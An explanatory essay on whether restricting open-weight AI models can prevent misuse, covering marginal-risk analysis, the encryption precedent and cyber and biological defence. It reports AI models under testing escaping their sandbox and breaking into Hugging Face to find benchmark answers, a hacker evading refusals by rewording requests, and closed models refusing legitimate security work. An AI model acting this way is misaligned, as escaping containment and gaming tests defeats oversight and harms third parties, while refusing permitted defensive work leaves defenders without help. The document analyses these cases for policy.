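# Can restricting open-weight AI models prevent misuse?

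## What is released when an AI model is made open, and what can be restricted

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download the model, change it and run it on their own machines. DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen models and OpenAI's gpt-oss are examples. Outsiders can use a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, only through its developer's service or through partners the developer approves. Researchers, companies and governments use open-weight models for many lawful purposes, but the same files are available to people who want to break into computers, build a weapon or defraud someone. Developers and governments disagree about whether to withhold some of these files. Much of what goes into a model is already public, so withholding one file may achieve little if other people can rebuild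 it from published papers.

### What goes into a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research by more than 100 experts, describes how developers build a model in stages. They first collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, and whenever it makes a mistake, an algorithm slightly adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections inside its network. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but is not yet much use as an assistant. Post-training, a later and lighter round of training on chosen examples and feedback, turns the base model into a useful assistant. The developer then adds components around it, such as a chat window, web access and filters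 against harmful requests.

Some of these ingredients are information, which costs almost nothing to copy. Others are scarce.

| Component | What it consists of | Does it copy freely? |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Papers on network designs and training techniques | Yes, and nobody can recall a paper |
| Code | Software for training and running models | Public code does; leading developers keep much of their own private |
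| Data | Web text, licensed material, human-labelled examples | Partly; cleaned and labelled collections often stay with whoever paid for them |
| Compute | Computing power: chips, data centres, electricity | No, it is physical and expensive |
| Staff experience | Knowing which settings work and how to rescue a failing training run | Slowly, mostly when people change jobs |
| Finished weights | A large file of numbers | Yes, as soon as one copy is out |

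According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), a few firms in a few countries hold most of the computing power, data and engineering talent needed to build AI models, and at several steps of the chip supply chain a single company has 80% or more of the world market.

Finished weights are unusual among the items in the table because they are as easy to copy as a paper, yet contain the result of all the compute, data and experience that went into them. Anyone who downloads them avoids the expense of developing the model. Running the largest models still takes powerful hardware. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, conclude that the direct risk from frontier models, the most capable existing at a given time, therefore lies mainly with well-resourced actors. But they add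 that a skilled team can remove a model's protections once and publish the altered copy, which people without that skill can then download.

Developers can also copy some of a closed model's capabilities without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites cases in which researchers did this with as few as 1,000 examples. Because distillation requires a stronger model, it cannot by itself advance the frontier, but it helps other developers follow.

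### Open weights and open source

Access to an AI model can range from secret to fully public. A developer can keep a model in-house, offer it through an app, or let other companies' software send it requests. It can also let customers fine-tune the model, meaning train it a little further to change its behaviour, while keeping the weights on its own servers. All of these arrangements count as closed. BigScience's BLOOM is among the most open projects, as it was released with its weights, training data and code.

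Most AI releases that people call "open source" are far from fully open. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that in software the term means anyone may read, modify and redistribute the code, whereas AI developers commonly publish the weights and withhold the training data and much of the code. Someone who downloads such a model can adapt it but cannot reproduce it from scratch. This is a loss for science but matters much less for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run and alter the model.

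### What a developer gives up

Developers of closed models layer several safeguards against misuse. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring it once it is in use. Only the trained refusals are part of the weights, and users can often remove them with further training. Filters are separate programs. A developer can publish them alongside the model, but a person running it at home can leave them off, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes disabling them as trivial.

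Developers also cannot monitor how people use downloaded copies of a model. A company that runs a model as a service can check who its customers are, notice someone working step by step towards an attack, and close the account. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, observe that nobody can do this centrally for a model that runs on other people's computers.

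Two OpenAI releases illustrate how publishing a model's weights limits a developer's ability to fix it later. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It gave up that option for gpt-oss-120b when it published the model's weights that August. Users were soon downloading the model more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. If a similar fault had been found, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but only people who chose to install it would have received the fix. Tse and colleagues, who wrote their framework for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, call release one-directional because a developer can open a closed model at any time but can't reverse that decision.

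Closed models are still not safe from misuse. The United Nations panel rates the developer's ability to limit misuse as "almost none" for open-weight models and "maximum but currently insufficient" for closed ones.

### Where access can be restricted

Companies and governments can intervene at six points: when someone publishes methods, publishes weights, hosts copies, uses a model, sells chips, or accesses a model that someone else runs.

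Leading companies already say little about how they train their models, partly to protect trade secrets. This secrecy slows future imitators, but it doesn't affect techniques that are already published, and another laboratory may discover and publish a technique that one keeps secret.

Withholding weights, by contrast, takes effect before any outside copy exists. A developer can refuse to publish the weights or can delay their release. Z.AI chose to delay with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then a wider group got access through Z.AI's service, and the weights followed only after the safety evaluations were complete. This kind of staged release allows time for testing and for repairs elsewhere. Giving the weights to a limited group is riskier. Meta meant LLaMA 1 for approved researchers in early 2023, but the weights were soon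 circulating publicly. Thieves could also take weights that a developer never meant to share, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take down copies of a model after its release. This significantly hinders casual users but only slightly hinders determined people, who can find the file elsewhere or may already have it. Tse and colleagues also report that restrictions on the original do not reliably carry over when somebody uploads a modified copy.

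Rules on use restrict what people may do with a model without changing the released file. Many open-weight models come with licences that forbid certain purposes, but a licence deters only people who expect someone to enforce it. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta's models, which Chinese military researchers allegedly used despite an explicit ban in the licence. Criminal law applies to fraud or hacking regardless of the tool used, but enforcing it involves the usual difficulty of finding the offender.

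Governments can limit who buys chips because chips are physical objects that come from a few suppliers. These limits affect the training of new models and the running of very large ones, but they don't help against a model small enough to run on a laptop.

The last of the six points, access to a hosted model, applies to open-weight models as well as closed ones. Many people use open-weight models on rented computers, and companies that specialise in hosting know which models they are running. These companies can check customers and cut off abusers much as a closed developer does. Limiting access to closed models also makes distillation harder, because an imitator needs their outputs.

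### Misuse, and how much a release adds to it

Misuse here means deliberately using a model to do harm, and the debate concerns four main kinds. The first is cyberattacks, in which people use models to find weaknesses in software or write malicious code. The second is biological weapons, where people worry that a model could help someone obtain, grow or spread a dangerous pathogen. The third is sexual abuse images, including synthetic images of children and fake nudes of real adults made without their consent. The fourth is fraud, including scams that use a cloned voice to persuade a victim that a relative or employer urgently needs money.

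Image generators that can produce abuse material run on an ordinary laptop, and one offender with an old model can seriously harm a particular person. Help with a biological weapon, by contrast, matters most when it comes from a very capable model, and a single successful attack could kill a great many people. A rule that covers only frontier models might therefore reduce the risk of a biological attack without limiting the production of abuse images.

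To judge what a particular release contributes, most analysts now ask about its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what people could already do with other models and tools. The framework comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. In simple form:

*marginal risk = risk with the model openly available − risk in the comparison case*

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" sets out six steps for assessing the misuse risk of open models. An analyst identifies the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources; establishes how much of that risk exists without open models; lists the existing defences; looks for evidence that open models add to the risk; assesses how easily new defences could handle the added risk; and states the assumptions and uncertainties. The paper checks seven earlier studies of misuse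 against these steps and finds six of them incomplete.

Their own two trial runs reached opposite conclusions. For software that searches automatically for security weaknesses, they judged the marginal risk low because attackers had possessed such tools for years, defenders could use the new ones too, and there was no evidence of criminals succeeding with open models. For fake sexual images, they judged it considerable because open models let people with no expertise produce images of a specific person, and good defences were hard to find. The judgement on software weaknesses dates from early 2024. It assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not give attackers the advantage. Both assumptions need checking again with every generation of models.

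How much risk an open release adds depends on what it is compared with. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's pre-release study of gpt-oss-120b, compared the model with open and closed models that people could already use. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that, on a test of practical biology knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model and about level with open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Compared with those open models, the release added almost nothing on this measure. The addition looks larger when compared with textbooks and web search alone, since the best models on the test came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Compared with the closed model, gpt-oss-120b has nearly the same knowledge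 but different supervision, so the added risk depends on how well the closed model's safeguards work. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that they work well.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that organisations share no baseline for comparison and notes that companies measure themselves against their competitors' models. If every developer compares its new model only with the last one another developer released, each increase in risk can look negligible while together they add up to a large one.

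### Possible, effective, worthwhile

People debating open weights often conflate three separate questions: whether anyone can keep a capability from spreading, whether doing so reduces misuse, and whether that reduction outweighs the downsides of the restriction.

OpenAI could easily have kept gpt-oss-120b private, but judging by that one biology test, this would have achieved little because comparable models were already available to download. Kapoor and colleagues consider it generally infeasible to stop the spread of image generators that already run on phones and laptops, but they think authorities can and should act against versions that people have tailored to produce sexual images of others. So even within one kind of misuse, whether restriction is possible depends on which models it targets.

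Restricting access to a model's weights can also prevent beneficial uses. Some safety research requires direct access to weights. A hospital may need to run a model on its own premises so that patient records never leave, and speakers of a small language may have to adapt a model themselves because no large company will do it for them. The paper presenting the marginal-risk framework states that the framework offers no way to weigh the benefits of a release against the added risk, and that it leaves out the benefits lost by keeping a model closed. Someone who knew the marginal risk of a release exactly would still have to decide how much risk its benefits justify.

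## The view that AI is mathematics and code and cannot be banned

The simplest objection to restricting AI models is that it can't be done. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave the best-known version in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He rejected four of five common fears about AI but accepted the fifth, that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things. He wrote that criminals, terrorists and hostile governments would find AI useful, as people have found every tool since fire and rocks, and his only objection was to the idea that a ban was a possible answer.

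Andreessen's reason was that AI, unlike plutonium, is made from "the easiest material in the world to come by – math and code". Thousands of free courses, books, papers and videos teach people to build it, and new open-source versions appear every day. He thought that stopping this would require a world government to monitor every computer, with "jackbooted thugs in black helicopters seizing rogue GPUs" (GPUs are the chips on which most AI runs), and that such a government would leave no society worth protecting. He proposed instead that police enforce the existing laws against hacking, theft and terrorism, and that governments use AI for defence. Mind Matters quotes him recalling that he later told senior staff in the Biden White House that they could not control open-source AI because "it's just math and code on the internet".

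Alan Jacobs, who published a hostile running commentary on Andreessen's essay, agreed with much of this passage. But he objected that every technology lends itself to some uses more than others, so people have to judge case by case. The same applies to the different things the essay calls "AI", which include a free course, a chip and a finished model.

People who reached the same conclusion in 2026 often did so for different reasons. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" because free models have improved so fast. Kimi 2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, compared well with closed models only one or two months older on structured cybersecurity tasks, though it was worse at finding and exploiting weaknesses. Uren wants governments to prepare for a world in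 which anyone can run the equivalent of Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, on a desktop computer. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, in order to disagree, as writing that published weights "are shared globally in minutes". On Peng's argument, a US ban would stop law-abiding Americans while bad actors abroad downloaded the model anyway. JP Schnapper-Casteras, a fellow of the Atlantic Council, wants regulators to "focus on conduct, not code", and compares proposals to ban Chinese models with Washington's campaign against strong encryption in the 1990s.

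Andreessen's version is the most general, and it has four steps:

1. The ingredients of AI are public knowledge.
2. No government can recall public knowledge without intolerable policing.
3. So anyone determined enough can have a capable model.
4. So bans cannot prevent misuse.

### From public knowledge to a working model

The first step is mostly true. Trade secrets aside, anyone with patience can learn how a language model works and train a small one. The second step is true of knowledge, since no government can make people forget a paper. It is also true of files people have already downloaded, because the police would have to search private computers to delete every copy.

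Controls on hardware would need much less policing than controls on software. From the New World's *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized* opposes restrictions on software and publication because of the surveillance they would require, but concedes that governments could limit hardware without seriously overriding individual rights. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, by the blogger Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten, defends Plan A, a 2026 proposal for the United States and China to control AI development together. Under Plan A, chip factories, companies that buy AI chips and the data centres that house them would register with the government and submit to inspections. Alexander compares this with American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax, which are a nuisance for doctors and patients but have not produced a police state. One advanced AI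 chip, the H100, costs $40,000, so inspectors would have no reason to look inside a laptop. Plan A's designers estimate that training a single frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers. The plan would end the training of new open-weight models after 2030 but would not involve searching for old ones.

Andreessen's worry is still partly justified. If production of consumer devices seemed likely to reach about twice today's level, Plan A's designers would consider rationing them or redesigning their chips. They also want software in data-centre chips that would let either government halt the work. Those are large powers, and Alexander accepts that the end of new open-weight models would be a real loss of freedom. But the plan does not require a government to monitor all computers, which Andreessen said any effective ban would require.

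The argument fails at its third step. Taking every free course gives someone knowledge, but not the compute to train a frontier model or the finished weights that would make training unnecessary. Alexander puts the cost of training the latest open-weight models at more than $100 million. IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* compares compute to oil and steel capacity in earlier periods because it is scarce, concentrated and possible to control.

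Andreessen described AI as many people had once expected it to be. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander recalls objecting in 2016 to OpenAI's original plan to publish its work. He and other critics assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, and that anyone with the latest one could run a frontier laboratory. They didn't yet know how much would depend on compute and large-scale training. Someone who downloads a model today still needs both to build its successor.

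The contrast with plutonium has the same flaw, because Andreessen compares the material for a bomb with the knowledge for an AI model. Much of the knowledge for a bomb is public too. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from unclassified sources, and they produced a credible design. The main obstacle for would-be nuclear powers has been getting plutonium or enriched uranium. Advanced chips are a similar but looser bottleneck for training a frontier model, since manufacturers sell them in huge numbers for ordinary business.

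Unlike nuclear material such as plutonium, finished weights can be copied, so a developer who publishes them still has them while everyone else can get a copy. Andreessen's argument holds only for weights that are already public, which spread as freely as the papers and courses he had in mind. His third step therefore also needs the premise that somebody with enough compute will train a capable model and then either publish it or have it stolen.

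The weights of many models have already been published. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), in July 2026, and the newsletter PolisPandit declared that it "cannot be stopped". That is a fair description of Kimi K3, but Moonshot AI has yet to decide whether to publish its next model. Alexander points out that the future of open weights depends on a few Chinese companies continuing to spend billions of dollars on models they give away, while their own government grows more sceptical. A government has more time to change its mind about closed models. Masnick (2026) reported on the site Techdirt that Anthropic shut off access to its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026, after the Trump administration placed export controls on them.

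People who favour caution agree that nobody can recall published weights. That makes a late ban hopeless, but it also makes the decision to publish more serious. In its position on open-weight models, Anthropic lists this permanence among the reasons they may carry more risk than closed ones, and Özcan and colleagues use it to argue for safety assessments before release.

### The encryption precedent

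Supporters of Andreessen's view can point to the US government's attempt to control encryption software, which it largely abandoned. At the start of the 1990s, the government classed strong encryption programs as munitions, and exporting one required a licence from the State Department. Officials treated posting a program on the internet as exporting it, because foreigners could download it. They feared that strong encryption would leave American intelligence agencies unable to read foreign messages.

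In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, which let people strongly encrypt messages on a home computer. He gave it away, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal investigators spent about three years examining whether Zimmermann had broken the export rules, and prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code, the human-readable text of the program, as a book. The government restricted the export of software on a disk but did not stop the export of printed books, and a reader abroad could scan the pages and turn them back into a working program. Volunteers in Europe did this with a later version in 1997.

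Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, fought the rules in court. He had devised an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, recounts that the State Department refused him permission to share either the source code or the academic paper describing it. A federal district court ruled that both were speech under the US Constitution's First Amendment, which protects free expression.

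In 1999 a Ninth Circuit appeals panel also ruled for Bernstein, by two votes to one and on narrower grounds. The government argued that it was regulating what the code could do, regardless of any ideas it expressed. The majority answered that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, and that programmers write it partly for other people to read. They declined to extend this reasoning to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes.

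That decision never became binding law. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges, and before they could rule, the government let Bernstein post his paper and code, in what Rozenshtein describes as a settlement. Other courts took up the reasoning anyway. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit applied the First Amendment to a program that unlocked DVDs but upheld an order against distributing it. Courts can therefore treat code as speech and still allow the government to restrict it.

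Meanwhile, the government had loosened the rules itself. In 1996 President Clinton took commercial encryption off the State Department's munitions list and put the Commerce Department in charge of its export. In January 2000 the Commerce Department allowed people to put encryption source code on the internet if they notified the government, and let companies export most retail encryption products after a single review. American software firms had complained for years that they were losing business to foreign competitors because of the controls, and online shopping needed strong encryption in every country.

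Weights that a developer has already published closely resemble encryption software. Like PGP, they are files that cross borders in minutes, and investigators can't get them back. The export controls on encryption also placed the greatest burden on companies that obeyed them, and Peng expects a ban on open-weight models to do the same.

Before the code or weights are published, encryption and AI models are very different. A competent programmer in the 1990s could read a paper about strong encryption, write the program and run it on a home computer. Enthusiasts fitted one method into a few lines of code and printed it on T-shirts. Someone who understands Kimi K3 just as well can't write out its weights, because the numbers come only from training. PGP's source code fitted in a single book, whereas Kimi K3's weights, at a thousand numbers to the page, would fill 2.8 billion pages.

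The encryption methods of the 1990s also remain secure with a long enough key, so once PGP was released, the government had little left to protect. AI developers, by contrast, release more capable models every few months and decide each time whether to publish the weights. A government that acted too late to restrict one model may therefore still be able to restrict a later, more dangerous one.

Lawyers disagree about whether *Bernstein* helps people who want to publish weights. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks it does not. He argues that programmers read source code to learn how a program works, but even a skilled engineer can learn almost nothing by reading billions of weights, whose main purpose is to make a computer do something. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that does not make padlocks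 speech. Another article on the legal site Lawfare argues instead that language models have a clear claim to count as "pure speech". *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) still treated the question as unsettled in October 2026. Even a clear answer would do little for Andreessen's argument, because it would settle only whether a ban is lawful in the United States, and he claims that no ban can work anywhere.

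### A ban that leaks and a ban that does nothing

The encryption controls did not stop strong encryption from spreading abroad, but they still changed what most people used. For several years Netscape, then the leading maker of web browsers, offered strong encryption with 128-bit keys in the United States and a 40-bit version abroad. A 40-bit key has only about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez used a network of computers to find one in eight days by trying possible values. Foreigners who cared about secrecy could get the encryption program PGP, but most used the browser they had, which suited American intelligence agencies and left ordinary customers poorly protected.

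In his fourth step, Andreessen overlooks this partial effect by treating a ban that some people evade as one that achieves nothing. He doesn't apply that standard to his own proposal, which relies on laws against hacking, theft and terrorism. People break those laws constantly, but few would repeal them for that reason. Schnapper-Casteras doesn't treat all restriction as futile either. One of the tools he prefers to a ban on models is limiting prohibited entities' access to advanced chips and large-scale computing.

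MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, answers Peng similarly. Governments outlaw guns, copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material even though determined people still obtain them. A US ban on a dangerous model would bind Hugging Face and the big cloud companies, and would push the model into the same underground markets as stolen credit cards, where ordinary users rarely go. Pirated films and abuse images are better comparisons than guns because, like models, they are files that can be easily copied. But MacCarthy doesn't estimate how many people a ban would deter, and he exaggerates when he writes that bad actors would have to go through such platforms, since they can also pass files directly to one another.

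How much an imperfect ban achieves depends on who would have misused the model. Suppose a ban deters nine in ten of them. If thousands of people would have used the model to make fake nude pictures of acquaintances, most of that harm might disappear. But a well-funded group preparing a biological attack would probably be among the one in ten who still find a copy, so the ban would do almost nothing to stop it. Never publishing the weights would work far better against such a group, but only until another developer published a comparable model.

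Even if nobody evades a ban, it can be useless when the people it is meant to stop have other tools. Uren describes a careless hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies using two closed models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. He told the models he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, they flagged ten violations, and each time he reworded the request and carried on. A ban on open-weight models would not have hindered him, but better checks on who was using the closed ones might have.

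Some bans would also restrict the wrong people. Although Anthropic is concerned about open weights, it argues that forbidding American businesses to use such models would not reduce the danger of cyberattacks and biological attacks. The businesses would obey, but attackers could keep using the copies they already had.

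## The view that open models make society safer

Many companies and researchers think a ban on open-weight models would do harm even if it worked, because it would take capable models away from people who defend computer systems, look for faults in AI, or live in countries that cannot train their own models.

### The letter of July 2026

The most widely backed statement of this view is the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July, when US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with organising the letter. The copy Nvidia posted has 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Andreessen Horowitz and the security company CrowdStrike. Willison put the number at 235 by 2 August, and Microsoft counted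 more than 270 a day later. OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX had signed by then, but Anthropic had not.

The signatories accept that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them, and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they argue that publication is still safer overall. Outsiders who can examine a model will find its weaknesses and build safeguards for it, and defenders need models about as capable as those attackers use. If everyone relies on a handful of closed models, a breach or hidden fault in one of them affects everybody. The signatories also expect open weights to make developers, cloud companies and chipmakers compete, which should lower prices. They ask the government to fund computing power and shared datasets for startups and researchers, and to avoid "premature restrictions".

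Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied three days later. He agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He disputed the claims about safeguards and defence.

### Inspection

The argument about inspection borrows from open-source software, where any programmer can read the code, find a flaw and submit a fix. Nobody can read weights that way, but researchers who have them can observe what happens inside the network, retrain it or switch off parts of it. They can't do any of this through a chat window. Research has benefited from this access. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) identified more than 250 publications that used open models in ways that required the weights.

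There is less evidence that inspection makes the released models themselves safer. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four standards for evaluating open-weight models and checked 37 model families against them. One family met all four, and most met none. Outsiders can do some of the missing tests later, but *Project Greenhouse* (2026) warns that retraining a model until it behaves well on the tests does not show that it is free of hidden backdoors, meaning harmful behaviour that a secret trigger sets off.

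The comparison with software also fails for repairs. Updating a browser protects the person who uses it, so most people have a reason to do it. A model with better safeguards mainly protects other people from its user, and a user who wants to do harm will keep the old copy.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, an AI agent broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, which gave the signatories an example for their argument about defence. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing which model had carried it out. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack.

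OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models can exploit weaknesses in software. To find the limits of the models' abilities, it had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks and turned off the filters that block such work for customers. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models got out by exploiting an unknown flaw in the intermediary program that brought in software packages. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's answers. They used a malicious dataset to run code on one of Hugging Face's machines, then collected credentials and moved through the company's internal systems.

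After Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring flagged an intrusion, staff wanted AI agents to go through a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what had happened. They first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The work involved submitting real attack commands and exploit code, and the models refused many of these requests because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, and ran it on the company's own machines, so the analysis did not send the attacker's data or the stolen credentials outside the company. They finished in hours what would usually take days.

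Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and online educator, cited the Hugging Face case in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* as clear evidence that open models make defence easier. Soon afterwards, in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, he reported that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had both refused to complete a security review of OpenWorker, an AI agent his team had built, so the team used Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 instead. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) also uses the Hugging Face case to argue that the safeguards on closed models can create security problems of their own.

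These cases show that safeguards on closed models can hinder honest defenders, sometimes when they most need help. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack, but added that this "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

The incident is weaker evidence for the claim that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, but it was still good enough to analyse this attack. Hugging Face could still have used GLM-5.2 under a rule that withheld only the most dangerous new models. The attack also wasn't a failure of the safeguards on closed products, because OpenAI had deliberately weakened or removed them for the test. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*,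 treat the episode mainly as a failure to contain a model during testing.

Hugging Face's staff might also not have needed GLM-5.2 if they had obtained the right approval beforehand through an approved-user scheme, in which a developer relaxes its safeguards for customers it has checked. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, mentions that Anthropic had launched one such scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, by April. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its own scheme after the attack.

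Rob T. Lee, writing for the security training company SANS, is not persuaded: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." Lee co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident and tells readers to discount his enthusiasm for it, but he has a point, because even an approved customer depends on the provider's rules and continued service, and has to send sensitive logs to another company. In June, the government's export controls had cut off Anthropic's customers from Fable 5 for more than two weeks. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the administration to reverse course. They wanted access to closed models, though, so their complaint supports broad access for defenders but doesn't settle whether everyone should be able to download the weights.

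A model like GLM-5.2 protects an organisation better than a promise of access does, provided the organisation has the staff and hardware to run it. A small firm with neither would probably get more from an approved account.

### When attackers and defenders have the same model

If everyone has the same model, whether attackers or defenders gain more depends on how quickly defenders can fix weaknesses, how many systems stay unfixed, and how much defence costs compared with attack.

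Software companies can use a model to find flaws before attackers do. Schneier (2026) discusses the best-known case in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one release of its Firefox browser after testing it with Mythos Preview, an early version of Anthropic's restricted model. Mozilla wrote in *The zero-days are numbered*, "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." But Mozilla had access to the model while the public did not, so its success supports giving defenders a head start rather than giving everyone access at once.

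Once attackers have the model too, a published repair can help them, because comparing the old code with the new reveals the flaw. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, the model built working exploits for eight. It had the first within an hour of the patch going live, The Decoder reports, and the repaired version of Firefox did not ship until 18 days later. An attacker with this model could have targeted even the most careful users during those 18 days. For any one user, counting from the moment the repair becomes public:

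*period of exposure = time until the user installs the repair − time until an attacker has a working exploit*

A user who installs the repair after 18 days is never exposed to the exploit if it takes three weeks to build, but is exposed for almost the whole 18 days if it takes an hour. Defenders can use AI to write the repair faster, but AI cannot make millions of people install it. Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who update slowly, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026).

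Open-weight models can now do this work as well. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of research, includes an October 2026 experiment with Z.AI's GLM-5.3. The model used Firefox repairs that were public but had not yet shipped to build working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August on a two-week delay before Z.AI published these weights. The delay gave Z.AI's security partners time to find existing flaws, but it could not protect anyone from exploits built on later repairs. Each new repair gives attackers another chance to build an exploit before the repair reaches users.

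The number of unrepaired systems matters because an attacker can pick the weakest. Woodward and Rogoyski point to poorly funded organisations with old equipment, which face better-equipped attackers but lack the staff to use AI for defence. Open weights make the model cheaper for these organisations but don't provide the staff to use it. Large, well-run companies may therefore become safer while a local hospital or town council becomes less safe.

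An attack can also cost much less than the recovery. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found in March 2026 that a model's full attempt to break into a simulated company network cost about £65, though no public model finished the task at that time. The attack on Hugging Face got much further, and SANS reports that staff rebuilt roughly a third of the company's infrastructure because they could not tell leftover benchmark code from malware. However, Woodward and Rogoyski find that most AI-driven campaigns have exploited familiar failings, such as default passwords and unpatched systems, which organisations can fix without an advanced model.

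### Why biology is different

The signatories illustrate their argument about defence only with cybersecurity. Amodei thinks the argument could fail badly in biology. He worries that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to produce COVID-19 vaccines.

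The history of those vaccines supports him. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Moderna settled on its vaccine design within days. Trials, manufacturing and approval took most of the rest of the year. The first Americans outside trials received a vaccine that December, after about 300,000 people in the country had died of COVID-19, and half the world's population didn't have a first dose until late 2021. A better model could have saved only a few days of design work. Software companies can copy a repair to millions of machines at almost no cost, whereas vaccine makers have to produce and deliver every dose.

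Equal access would therefore help defenders much less in biology than in software. There are also few enough vaccine developers that the developer of a closed model could approve each one individually. Amodei presents the asymmetry as a worry, and it is dangerous only if a model can take an attacker that far. He wants developers to test for this before they release a model.

### Who holds the power

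Restricting open weights leaves control of the most capable models with a few companies and any government that can give those companies orders. Supporters of open weights consider this a danger in itself, because companies and governments can misuse models too. Brookings adds that dominant firms may shape regulation to keep competitors out.

The June export controls gave other countries a concrete reason for this worry. The controls applied only to foreign users, but Anthropic could not quickly tell them apart from Americans, so everyone lost access, including government users in allied countries. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. A foreign government cannot remotely switch off ordinary open weights already stored on a country's own servers.

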